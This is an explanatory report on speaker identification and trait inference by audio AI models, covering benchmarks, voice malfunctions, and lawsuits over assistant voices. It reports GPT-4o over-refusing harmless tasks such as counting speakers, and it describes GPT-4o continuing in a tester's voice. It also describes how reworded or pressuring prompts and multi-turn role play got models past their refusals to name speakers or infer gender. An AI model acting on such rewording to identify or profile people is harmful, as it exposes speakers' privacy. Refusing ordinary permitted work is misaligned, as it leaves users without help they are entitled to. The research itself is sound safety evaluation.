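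The researchers removed clips in which the words alone would reveal the speaker. They had GPT-4o transcribe every clip and try to name the speaker from the transcript, using five different prompts, and dropped the clip if the correct name won the vote across the prompts. GPT-4o identified Trump from his words so often that only 31 of his clips remained, compared with 145 for the comedian Nikki Glaser.

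GPT-4o then received the remaining clips as audio, again with five prompts and a majority vote. The prompts included a claimed exception and urged the model to answer. They gave no list of names to choose from, so the model would almost never have been right by chance.

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio.

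| Speaker | Clips played to GPT-4o | GPT-4o refused | GPT-4o right when it answered | Gemini right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 31 | 16.1% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Kamala Harris | 131 | 6.9% | 72.1% | 32.2% |
| Grant Sanderson | 94 | 7.4% | 70.1% | 54.4% |
| Barack Obama | 92 | 2.2% | 64.4% | 35.3% |
| Vandana Shiva | 131 | 1.5% | 52.7% | 16.4% |
| Samuel Jackson | 123 | 2.4% | 49.2% | 11.5% |
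| Andrew Ng | 130 | 3.1% | 43.7% | 12.4% |
| Billie Eilish | 105 | 10.5% | 42.6% | 13.3% |
| Nikki Glaser | 145 | 6.9% | 40.7% | 5.8% |
| Fei-Fei Li | 130 | 3.1% | 35.7% | 30.2% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | 95 | 2.3% | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Ocean Vuong | 139 | 6.5% | 11.5% | 4.1% |

Across all 1,346 clips of the 12 people, GPT-4o refused about 5% of the time, named the right person about 45% of the time and gave a wrong answer about half the time. Wrong names can do harm too. If a man plays the model a recording of an anonymous threat and it names his innocent neighbour, he may act on the answer.

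GPT-4o refused to identify Trump more often than any other speaker, but it named him in all 26 of his clips that it answered. With so few clips, its true accuracy on his voice could be as low as about 89%.

Fame alone doesn't explain which voices the model recognised. It did more than twice as well on Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, as on the more famous Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast). Sanderson usually narrates alone, while Donaldson's videos are full of other people and noise. That could have made Donaldson's voice harder to learn in training or harder to pick out in the test.

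Gemini refused none of the clips for ten of the 12 people, 0.8% for Eilish and 2.8% for Glaser. Its accuracy averaged 24% across the 12 people, compared with 51% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had been trained to refuse this task. The two models had slightly different sets of clips, because the researchers removed those each model could identify from the transcript. Even so, Gemini almost never refused, so it probably named fewer people because it recognised fewer voices.

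Qwen2-Audio never refused outright, but many of its replies, such as "This is a rhombus," had nothing to do with the question. Depending on the speaker, 50.6% to 84.0% of its replies contained no name, and for eight of the 12 people it never gave the correct name. A test that counted only correct names would make Qwen look like the safest of the three models. He and colleagues attribute its low score to poor performance in general.

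### Limits of the naming test

The voting rule probably made GPT-4o look slightly more accurate than it was. When two names tied, He and colleagues broke the tie in favour of the correct one. If two prompts identified a clip of Andrew Ng correctly, two gave the same wrong name and the fifth gave a different wrong name, the clip counted as a success. A real user wouldn't know which of the tied names to choose. The same rule made the earlier filter stricter, because it removed more clips whose words might have revealed the speaker.

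The vote could also hide some successful identifications. A user needs only one prompt to work, but a correct name from one prompt would lose the vote if the other four agreed on something else.

The filter can't rule out that the words helped GPT-4o identify a speaker. If a clip mentions neural networks and students, for example, the transcript might narrow the speaker down to a hundred possible lecturers, too many for GPT-4o to pick out Ng without also using his voice. The clips for each person also came from no more than two hours of audio and sometimes overlapped, so 130 clips are much weaker evidence than 130 separate recordings would be.

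He and colleagues put the pressure in the system message, which a company building an app on GPT-4o can write but a user of the ordinary ChatGPT app can't. The results therefore apply most directly to a company that wants its app to name speakers. An ordinary user would have to apply the same pressure in conversation, where OpenAI's own instructions take priority, and the refusals might hold better.

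### The same recordings with different wording

The naming experiment doesn't include a refusal rate for plain requests, so we can't tell how much the prompts lowered GPT-4o's refusals. He and colleagues did compare refusals with and without the prompts for gender and ethnicity, which they also count among the traits OpenAI trained the model not to infer.

To test gender, the researchers used 43 synthetic voices reading two short statements. GPT-4o refused all 258 plain requests, including those that asked for a best guess even if it was unsure. The researchers then placed the question inside an administrative task and allowed only two answers. GPT-4o gave the right gender 93.2% of the time in one version and 90.7% in the other. Since the recordings were the same, the new wording must have caused the change. The researchers added the task and the two-answer limit together, so the result doesn't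 show which mattered more.

The ethnicity test used recordings of real people, ten from each of seven groups. GPT-4o again refused every plain request. When given a task and a fixed list of seven answers, it refused 43% of the requests and got about a third of the others right, while guessing would get one in seven right.

Accuracy was 91.3% for Black or African American speakers and zero for three other groups, including Middle Eastern or North African speakers. The 91.3% is hard to interpret because He and colleagues don't report how often the model wrongly chose each answer. A model that labeled every speaker Black or African American would score 100% for that group without being able to tell speakers apart.

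Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than GPT-4o on He and colleagues' test about emotions at work. It always refused when given a transcript and never when given the recording.

### Deciding whether two voices match

GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the time on the "speaker recognition" task in *SEA-SpeechBench*, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, but that task measures speaker verification rather than identification. The researchers joined two recordings with a short beep between them and asked whether the same person spoke in both, so the model never had to name anyone.

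The researchers suspect that OpenAI's safety training caused the refusals. If so, the training went beyond its stated purpose, because OpenAI's published rule is about identifying people, and comparing two strangers' voices doesn't identify either of them.

GPT-4o was right about every pair it did answer, yet the benchmark gives it a score of only 14.49% on this task. The discussion calls that figure accuracy, but it is a macro-F1 score. For each possible answer, "same" or "different", F1 combines two measures:

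F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision and R is recall, which OpenAI also reports for its output voice classifier. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "same" and "different". A refusal lowers recall because it leaves a pair unlabeled, but it doesn't affect precision.

If GPT-4o answered 10.5% of each kind of pair and every answer was right, P would be 1 and R would be 0.105. The score would then be 2 × 0.105 / 1.105, or 19.0%. GPT-4o scored almost exactly that, 19.04%, when the questions were in local languages.

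The 14.49% is for questions in English. It can be lower because the researchers averaged separate scores for eight datasets. If the datasets were equally large and GPT-4o had answered 42% of the questions in two of them and none in the other six, it would still have answered 10.5% overall, but the average score would be 14.8%. The score mostly measures how often GPT-4o refused.

Perfect accuracy on the answered pairs is surprising, because the other models did badly. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 58.01%, when random guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o itself had trouble noticing a changed speaker in the SpeakerSleuth test. OpenAI's model may be able to compare voices well but usually decline to, or it may have answered only the easiest pairs, such as a man followed by a woman. The results don't describe the pairs it answered, so they can't show how well it would have done on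 the rest.

### Three refusal rates for one model

The results for GPT-4o look contradictory when they stand side by side.

| Test | Request | Wording | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Name someone the model should not name | Not published | 98% handled correctly |
| *SEA-SpeechBench* | Say whether two clips have the same speaker | Standard test question | 89.5% |
| He and colleagues | Name a public figure | Claims an exception and presses for an answer | 1.5% to 16.1%, by speaker |

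All three can be correct. Wording probably explains most of the gap between OpenAI's figure and the Princeton one, because in the gender test, rewording the question took the model from refusing every time to answering correctly almost every time. If OpenAI's test consisted mainly of plain questions, the same model would likely produce both the 98% success rate and the Princeton results.

The choice of voices matters too. He and colleagues used only public figures, many of whom the model could recognise, while OpenAI's test may have included many people it could not.

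OpenAI may also have scored replies differently from He and colleagues, who counted any attempt at a name as an answer, even a wrong one. GPT-4o changed after its release, so the researchers may not all have tested the same version.

A developer judging whether the refusals will hold when users push should give the Princeton figure more weight than its own 98%, at least for well-known voices, because users who are refused a name will try asking in another way.

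### Guessing a speaker's traits

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would guess personal traits from a voice. The benchmark contains 22,064 clips and covers eight traits, including age, accent, income and weight. Most of the recordings are public lectures, and the researchers took the speakers' details from official biographies and public records. They discarded any detail that their software had inferred, and people checked the rest.

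Their standard request already gave the model an expert role and told it to attend only to the sound of the voice, so the refusal rates below were measured under some pressure.

| Trait | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Qwen3-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100.0% | 0.8% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Income | 94.2% | 46.3% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| Education | 65.0% | 29.2% | 29.7% | 0.3% |
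| Gender | 63.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Social stratum | 49.3% | 5.1% | 41.3% | 0.2% |
| Age | 25.9% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Health | 20.2% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o-Audio refused 59% of requests on average across the eight traits, the highest rate of any model, but the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused slightly more questions about income and more than four times as many about health. StepAudio2 and Qwen2-Audio refused almost nothing. The results for GPT-4o-Audio may belong to a smaller model, because the appendix lists GPT-4o-mini-audio instead.

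GPT-4o-Audio's refusals only loosely match OpenAI's rules, under which the model should decline to guess someone's gender identity but may offer a hedged opinion about an accent. It refused 63.4% of questions about gender and 54.4% of those about accent, so it treated the two similarly.

A refusal rate can understate how often a model avoids a question. GPT-4o-Audio refused 63.4% of the gender questions and got 4.3% right, and the judging software counted the rest, almost a third, as wrong answers. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so the model probably described the voice without naming a gender, which the software counted as a wrong guess.

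High refusal rates don't guarantee low disclosure either. GPT-4o-Audio declined 65% of questions about education, but it was right on 59% of those it answered, so it gave the correct answer to 20.7% of all education questions. Only Qwen3-Omni-Flash answered a larger share correctly, at 58.3%.

Models that seldom refuse can't always infer much about a speaker. The nine models that Wang and colleagues list as open source identified gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average, but most people could do the same. Income is harder to judge from a voice. MERaLiON, a model from Singapore, never refused to guess income and scored 51.7%, but its guesses hardly changed when the researchers gave it empty audio, so it seems to have favoured common answers whoever was speaking.

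The clips used for the health results came from a collection of coughs, sighs, laughter and similar sounds, so a correct guess may depend on recognising a cough rather than on anything in the person's speaking voice.

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite, adding a short safety note that instructed six models, not including GPT-4o, to avoid speculating about sensitive traits. The average refusal rate rose from 27.8% to 99.9% for income and from 5.2% to 58.0% for education, but stayed below 1% for gender. A line of text can therefore make some models refuse much more often, but whoever controls the instructions can delete that line.

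### Newer models and a different kind of privacy

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, repeated the test for five of HearSay's traits with a partly newer set of models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Most models rarely refused and still guessed some traits correctly. GPT-4o-Audio again refused much more often than the others. Since the traits came from HearSay, the two studies are not fully independent.

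GPT-4o-Audio did much worse on another of the benchmark's privacy tests, in which users asked about sensitive subjects, such as a pregnancy or upcoming layoffs, while other people were audibly nearby. The considerate response would be to warn the user or wait before answering. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly 91.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-4o's reluctance to profile speakers therefore seems to come from specific training rather than general caution about what a recording reveals. That fits OpenAI's account of training the model on requests to identify speakers and infer their traits. It also helps explain the Princeton results, since a model that has learned to decline certain kinds of request may not recognise the same request in another form.

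### Repetition and longer conversations

He and colleagues always took GPT-4o's most probable reply, so asking the same question twice would have produced the same answer. Consumer assistants normally choose their words with some randomness, and a user can simply try again. If a model refused each attempt independently with probability q, the chance that it refused n attempts in a row would be

qⁿ

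With q at 0.98, that chance falls to about 50% after 34 attempts. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent, and some clips are much easier to refuse than others. Still, it shows that a refusal rate for single requests can overstate the protection against a persistent user.

Users can also build up to a request gradually. In *VoxSafeBench*, models refused openly harmful requests well until the researchers tried to bypass their safeguards. Attempts spread over several turns, with sustained role play and misleading chains of logic, weakened refusals more than single messages did. Refusals weakened more in models that reasoned at length before answering than in the standard versions.

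Those conversations concerned harmful content such as dangerous instructions, and the researchers didn't try the same approach on speaker identification. Spoken harmful requests also produced less damaging replies than typed ones, because the models more often gave a short refusal. Speaker identification might not benefit from this, since the voice to be identified always reaches the model as audio.

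None of these studies tested GPT-Live, and OpenAI has not published the results of its own speaker identification tests on those models.

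## Have deployed assistants kept to their approved voices?

OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that ChatGPT's voice could change pitch unexpectedly and, on rare occasions, produce sounds like adverts or background music. Its published example of the model copying the voice of someone it was talking to comes from tests before release, and it has not published how often the voice malfunctions in use. Two public disputes concern the approved voices. The actress Scarlett Johansson objected to ChatGPT's "Sky" voice in 2024, and the radio host David Greene is suing Google over the male voice in NotebookLM.

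### Faults since release

OpenAI planned to give Advanced Voice Mode to a small group of subscribers in late July 2024 and to all Plus subscribers that autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays full rollout of ChatGPT's new voice mode until fall*. OpenAI described its instruction never to sing as a measure for the limited first trial. A recording of ChatGPT singing in August 2024 would therefore show it breaking the instruction, but by 2025 OpenAI might have allowed singing.

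The recording in which GPT-4o bursts out with "No!" and continues in a tester's voice was made before release, as Heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* correctly reports. A listener could easily have taken it for a customer's recording, because it circulated on Reddit in August 2024, when some subscribers already had the feature. OpenAI ran its outside testing in four rounds, and testers used the ordinary iPhone app only in the last. The clip may come from an earlier round, with an unfinished model and fewer safeguards.

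OpenAI described two faults in Advanced Voice Mode in a release note of 7 June 2025, which the website Devicebase (2025) reposted. In tests of an update, the voice sometimes varied unexpectedly in tone and pitch, more noticeably with some preset voices than with others. As before the update, the feature also had "rare hallucinations", in which it produced sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. OpenAI wrote that it was still investigating the hallucinations.

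A change of pitch is a minor fault, because one person's voice can vary in pitch. Sounds resembling adverts could be more serious. Adverts often have an announcer, and if ChatGPT generated one, it probably used a voice OpenAI had not approved, which the output voice classifier should have stopped. However, the release note doesn't mention whether any of the snippets contained speech, and a jingle without words would contain no voice for the classifier to compare.

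A different safeguard should have blocked background music. In 2024, OpenAI said it had built filters to detect and block output containing music, mainly to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs. By June 2025, either those filters were missing some music or OpenAI had relaxed them.

A commenter on Hacker News guessed that the sounds came from training on podcasts. The guess fits how these models work. Adverts often follow pauses in podcasts, so a model trained on many episodes could give some probability to an advert when a conversation pauses.

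The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who reported hearing an advert mid-conversation, although OpenAI wasn't serving adverts at the time. On Hacker News, a frequent user described replies that ended with a "whoosh", like an email being sent, or a knock. ChatGPT didn't acknowledge the whoosh. These are written accounts, so readers can't check what either person heard.

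| What happened | Evidence | Released product? |
|---|---|---|
| The model continued in a tester's voice | Developer's statement, with a recording | No, tests before release |
| Tone and pitch varied unexpectedly | Developer's release note | Seen in tests of a 2025 update |
| Sounds resembled adverts, gibberish or music | Developer's release note | Yes |
| An advert played during a conversation | One user's report, repeated by The Decoder | Yes |
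| Replies ended with a whoosh or a knock | One user's comment on Hacker News | Yes |

Many of OpenAI's tests could not have found such sounds, because in 2024 OpenAI usually scored only the text of the model's replies. It used separate classifiers to check the audio.

### Impressions in an approved voice

A speech-native model can imitate a person's accent, rhythm and favourite phrases while still using a preset voice. Similarly, a woman doing an impression of the prime minister still has her own throat and mouth, and her friends can recognise both him and her.

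Users can ask for an impression by naming a person or by only describing how that person talks. A description is harder to refuse because it resembles many harmless requests. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT's voice features to practise languages and tell bedtime stories. These users may ask for a Mexican accent to learn from, or a growl for a bear in a story.

An output voice classifier may let an impression through. Suppose it compares the output's speaker embedding with the preset voice's and ends the conversation when their similarity falls below 0.6. The preset voice might score 0.85 when speaking normally and 0.72 when imitating a Texan film star's drawl, while a clone of the star's voice might score 0.2. With these invented numbers, the classifier stops the clone but passes the impression. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop the impression too, but it might also cut off the preset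 voice when it growls like a bear.

Designers of speaker embeddings want recordings of the same person to match even when the voice sounds different, because a bank's system should still recognise a customer who is angry or has a cold. If OpenAI's classifier compares vocal identity in this way, its perfect recall in the company's tests is little evidence that it catches impressions.

It is also unclear whether an impression breaks OpenAI's rules. GPT-4o is allowed to use only its preset voices, and an impression in a preset voice arguably complies. OpenAI's promise to stop GPT-Live "imitating a real person's voice" could cover a celebrity's delivery, or only the sound of the celebrity's voice. OpenAI also did not explain whether a good impression in a preset voice would have counted as a failure in its impersonation tests.

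Impressions are probably less useful than clones for fraud. A mother who gets a call for help would have a good chance of noticing that the voice isn't her son's, even if it uses his slang. A celebrity has more reason to object to an impression, since her manner of speaking may be part of what people pay for.

### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

An output voice classifier cannot detect that an approved voice resembles somebody else's, so it would have passed every sentence spoken by Sky.

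Sky was one of five ChatGPT voices OpenAI released in September 2023. The company spent five months choosing them with casting directors and talent agencies, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). In May 2024, it used Sky to demonstrate an updated ChatGPT. Many listeners thought the voice resembled Scarlett Johansson's, especially as she had voiced an operating system in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one word, "her", on the day of the demonstration.

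Johansson said Altman had twice asked to license her voice, the second time two days before the launch, and that she had declined. She found Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice. By her account in Fortune (2024), OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to withdraw Sky after her lawyers wrote to ask how the company had made it.

Altman replied that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, whom OpenAI had cast before contacting Johansson, and that the company had never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports much of this. Its reporters reviewed documents and heard brief recordings from the other actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky's. Her agent said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*.

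That is good evidence that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice, but weaker evidence about why it chose this actress from more than 400 submissions, since a casting team can prefer a familiar sound without telling the person auditioning. OpenAI said Altman had not followed the casting closely and had left it to Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. Murati told NPR that she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like until people made the comparison. Nobody outside the company has established whether Altman privately suggested Johansson as a model for the voice.

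At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to measure how closely Sky resembled the voices of about 600 professional actresses (NPR, *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, 2024). Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which would leave about a dozen closer matches. The models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as more similar to Sky than Johansson's.

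The researchers also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's, and that its delivery was more expressive than hers in *Her* and much more expressive than her normal speech. Johansson's voice was slightly breathier. The estimated length of the vocal tract, which runs from the throat to the lips, was the same for both. This match is weak evidence by itself, because many women have vocal tracts of similar length.

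Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". The ranking supports the listeners who heard a resemblance, because an actress picked at random would have a 2% chance of ranking that high. The ranking doesn't show what caused the resemblance, and Hathaway's higher scores don't suggest that OpenAI copied her voice.

IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reports a second analysis, by Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection. He found no match between the two voices and thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's. Gupta said his software had an advantage because it was trained on synthetic voices as well as real ones, but added that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it used.

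The two analyses are compatible. NPR's measured how similar Sky was to Johansson compared with other actresses, while Gupta's tested whether the voices came from the same person. Two sisters might sound very alike in the first test and still not match in the second. Neither analysis can settle Johansson's complaint if OpenAI hired another actress because she sounded like Johansson.

### David Greene's suit against Google

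NotebookLM is a Google tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast-style discussion between two AI hosts, one male and one female. In autumn 2024, friends and colleagues told David Greene, who presented *Morning Edition* on NPR for nearly a decade, that the male host sounded like him. Financial Express' *Journalist David Greene sues Google, alleges AI Tool cloned his voice* reports that one former co-worker asked Greene whether he had licensed his voice.

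In *Complaint*, filed in a California state court in January, Greene (2026) alleges that Google trained the product on his recordings and deliberately made the host sound like him. He says the host copies his cadence and mannerisms as well as the sound of his voice. Google calls the allegations baseless and says it based the male voice on a professional actor it hired and paid.

Greene's main technical evidence comes from a voice-recognition company that compared the host's voice with recordings from his shows. The company gave a "confidence rating" of 53% to 60% that the speaker was the same, on a scale from −100% to 100%, and it considers anything above 50% relatively high. It found little or no similarity between the host and other NPR presenters. Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

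The midpoint of the rating scale is zero, so a rating of 53% doesn't mean a roughly even chance. Converting the scale to run from 0 to 100 would change the range to 76.5 to 80, but those figures wouldn't be probabilities either. The rating may be cosine similarity multiplied by 100. The complaint mentions this measure, which is commonly used to compare speaker embeddings and runs from −1 to 1. The rating's meaning depends on how often recordings of two different men score as high, which the company could show by testing several hundred male broadcasters.

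A comparison of voices also can't fully support the chief executive's conclusion. Google could have trained on Greene's programmes and still taken the host's voice from its actor, or it could have hired an actor who happened to sound like Greene and never used a recording of him. Comparing the actor's natural voice with both the host's and Greene's would be more informative, as The Washington Post's recordings were in the dispute over Sky.

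Greene argues that the likeness can't be a coincidence. But he came forward because the host sounded like him, and another presenter might have done so if it had sounded like her or him instead. Suppose there are 1,000 well-known male broadcasters, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of resembling a given actor closely enough to fool his friends. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 86%

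The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the broadcasters as independent. Still, it shows how a striking resemblance to someone famous could be likely even if a resemblance to Greene in particular was unlikely. This argument is weaker for Sky, because Altman had sought Johansson's voice before anyone complained.

Some listeners may have recognised a style of presenting more than Greene himself. His complaint quotes two reviews. A writer for the Poynter Institute named him, which supports his case directly. The other reviewer heard the flow and cadence of a "typical NPR explainer", which could describe many presenters.

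That ambiguity could decide the case. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said in PC Gamer's *NotebookLM hit by lawsuit for its AI-generated radio host voice* that Greene may win if a jury finds that the voice is fully his, but may lose if it hears an archetypal newsreader's delivery learned from a large dataset. Jurors would then have to distinguish an impression from a copied voice by ear, whereas an output classifier uses a threshold.

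Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026, arguing that it was really about copying recordings and so belonged under copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent it back to state court in July. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he found that Greene's claims concern how the host sounds, not how Google made it. He compared them to those in *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which an advertiser told a singer to sound as much as possible like Bette Midler.

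Breyer didn't decide whether Google had imitated Greene. But if the state court also focuses on the output, Greene may not need to prove what was in Google's training data. He would still have difficulty proving that Google used his voice or set out to imitate it. In other suits, book narrators and others accuse Google and Meta of using their voices to develop AI systems. Both companies have asked federal judges to dismiss those cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

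*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that the state judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint states no valid claim even if its facts are true. Greene's claims can therefore go forward, but no court had decided whether they were true as of that report, on 29 October.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

The release note and users' accounts establish that ChatGPT sometimes made unintended sounds, though not how often. The number of public reports, R, depends on three quantities:

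R = N × d × q

The expected number of public reports is N × d × q, where N is the number of voice conversations, d is the share in which the listener hears a fault, and q is the share of those faults that somebody reports publicly. Suppose there are 100 million conversations a week. If one in a million has a fault and 1% of faults are reported, there will be about one report a week. If one in 10,000 has a fault and only 0.01% of faults are reported, there will also be about one report a week, although faults are a hundred times more common.

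N isn't public either, because OpenAI's figure of 150 million people a week includes users of Dictation, which only turns speech into text.

For a copied voice, q may be especially low because most people don't record their conversations and may not notice a slight change. When OpenAI's classifier works as described, it ends the conversation, which could look to the user like a bad connection. A false alarm would look the same, so even with every user complaint, researchers couldn't tell correct detections from false alarms.

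OpenAI is much better placed to measure d. It says in the GPT-Live system card that its monitoring lets it measure how common safety problems are. The card also reports tests on real users' audio, but these can't be used to measure d because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and scored the replies for disallowed content. The longer-term monitoring OpenAI announced with GPT-Live focuses mainly on emotional reliance.

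Counting the classifier's alarms would be a start, but it would leave out every fault the classifier missed. To find those, reviewers would have to listen to a random sample of conversations that ended normally. If one in a million of these contained a missed fault, reviewers would need to hear about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

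## What do the refusals cost, and when must a model tell speakers apart?

GPT-4o has refused harmless tasks that involve voices, such as counting the people in a recording, though its privacy training may not be the only reason. Other useful tasks require a model to tell voices apart, such as keeping one person's secret from another in a shared home. Most open models fail at this, but training improves them considerably.

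### What GPT-4o declined to do

In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), Lin, Yang and colleagues at National Taiwan University tested the October 2024 audio version of GPT-4o on Dynamic-SUPERB, a collection of 180 speech, music and sound tasks. The model got almost nothing right on some tasks that other models did well. When the researchers read its replies, they found that it was apologising and declining.

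Lin and colleagues counted refusals in two ways. A program searched the replies for words such as "sorry" and "apologize", and a separate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was a refusal. Llama misclassified some correct transcriptions as refusals, while the word search missed replies in which GPT-4o wrote out the lyrics instead of singing. The researchers inspected replies by hand to decide which count to trust.

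GPT-4o refused nearly every request to classify a speaker's age or gender. It also refused to count speakers, although a count does not reveal who they are.

On three tests of fake audio, GPT-4o's accuracy was 1.57%, 0% and 0% because it declined to answer almost every time. The clips contained artificial instrument sounds, altered background noise and synthetic singing, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would judge a suspicious call from a relative. These refusals probably made little difference to users, since the other audio models answered and did worse than random guessing.

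The restriction on output voices also seems to block legitimate uses. GPT-4o mostly refused to separate a mixture of voices, a task that Lin and colleagues call SUPERB SS. They suggest that it was avoiding speech in any voice outside its presets. A radio producer trying to rescue an interview in which two people talk at once would get the same refusal as someone trying to clone a voice.

### Why it declined

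In two of the tasks, the model must judge whether two clips have the same speaker. GPT-4o tended to refuse one, called Speaker Verification, and answer the other, SUPERB SV, although Lin and colleagues consider them fundamentally the same. If it had consistently followed a rule against comparing voices, it would have refused both. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions caused the difference, or possibly the quality of the recordings. Swapping the instructions while keeping the recordings the same would help settle this, but they report no such test.

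OpenAI's safety policy explains some of the refusals, since the company trained GPT-4o not to infer a speaker's gender identity. OpenAI has published no rule against counting speakers or detecting deepfakes, but Lin and colleagues speculate that it may have trained the model to refuse deepfake detection too.

They also suggest that GPT-4o declines tasks it would do badly, to avoid misleading people. The model often refused to identify chords or track a beat, requests that seem unlikely to break any privacy rule. It also answered only about 10% of multiple-choice questions about how far a speaker was from the microphone. When it could reply in its own words, it refused much less and often gave a range, such as 1.5 to 2 metres.

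Difficulty can't fully explain the refusals either, since GPT-4o evidently does not refuse whenever it is likely to make a mistake. On MMAU, a collection of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, it got about 40% wrong but refused only about 1%.

Of the possible explanations for the refusals, the wording of the question has the best support from other studies. In the gender test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o answered questions it had refused once they were reworded. In *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025), it classified gender with 86% accuracy in recordings from patients' homes, so it cannot have refused most of those requests. Refusals can also be indiscriminate. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), GPT-4o was asked what "the female" said in a recording where no woman spoke, and it replied that it couldn't identify specific speakers, although the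 question hadn't asked it to.

Over-refusal can also depend on the user's voice. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models on spoken requests that sound harmful but are not. With the words and background unchanged, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female voices. The benchmark does not cover speaker identification, but a similar difference there would make an assistant less useful to some people than to others.

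### When a refusal counts as a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether a model should estimate a speaker's age. *AudioTrust* (2025) treats any estimate as a breach of privacy. Under its scoring rules, a model that declines to give an exact age but says the speaker sounds mature gets two points out of five, because that still hints at the age.

The same caution can be a fault when the goal is child safety. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-audio never gave an age when asked an open question about how old a speaker was. It refused 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the study, and its other replies didn't contain an age either. A preview version of GPT-4o refused at most 6.8% of clips in two other studies, but those used different recordings, so the two models' rates aren't comparable.

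If a nine-year-old borrows her mother's phone, an assistant that ignores the sound of her voice may treat her as an adult. An assistant that estimates every speaker's age would profile many people who never asked for it. A benchmark's over-refusal rate therefore depends on which of these outcomes its designers consider worse. Developers have also made different choices about gender. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini and Qwen models answered for every clip when asked about gender.

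### Telling voices apart without naming anyone

Software that writes meeting notes must tell speakers apart to record that Priya, not Tom, agreed to call the supplier. It can do this without recognising either person, by labelling the voices "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and adding a name when somebody says it or the user supplies it.

Labels like these could help a deaf woman follow a family dinner through live captions, which are confusing when they don't show that the speaker has changed. They would help a blind man at a committee meeting less, because he can already hear the voice change and wants to know which of the nine members is speaking. A rule against naming people from their voices could therefore disadvantage him more than her. The studies of GPT-4o's refusals used recorded test questions and did not measure what blind or deaf users lose.

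*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models keep track of speakers, using 2,395 multiple-choice questions about recordings of meetings, broadcasts and everyday conversations. The recordings last about 90 seconds and have four speakers on average. GPT-4o chose the right number of speakers 40.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It has some ability to count speakers, but it errs often enough that avoiding mistakes could still be the reason for the refusals seen in Taiwan.

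Some questions came in two versions. To make the second, the researchers used voice cloning to move one sentence to another speaker, which changed the right answer but not the transcript. For example, Tom might say "I'll call the supplier" in the original clip, and Priya might say it in the altered one. A model that picks Tom both times because he has been talking about deliveries gets only the original right.

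The table shows results for questions about which sentences came from the same person.

| Model | Right on the original clip | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| A2R (Qwen3-Omni after training) | 91.6% | 70.8% |
| Guessing | 20.0% | 4.0% |

Even the best commercial model often relied on what a person was likely to say to tell who was speaking. As a result, meeting minutes could attribute a promise to the wrong person.

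To train A2R, Lee and colleagues used 5,242 real clips and 14,180 copies with swapped voices. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that NVIDIA applied to its audio model, and had A2R write a transcript with numbered speakers before answering. Each reply earned the reward

R = R_answer + 0.2 R_format + 0.5 (R_words + R_count + R_order)

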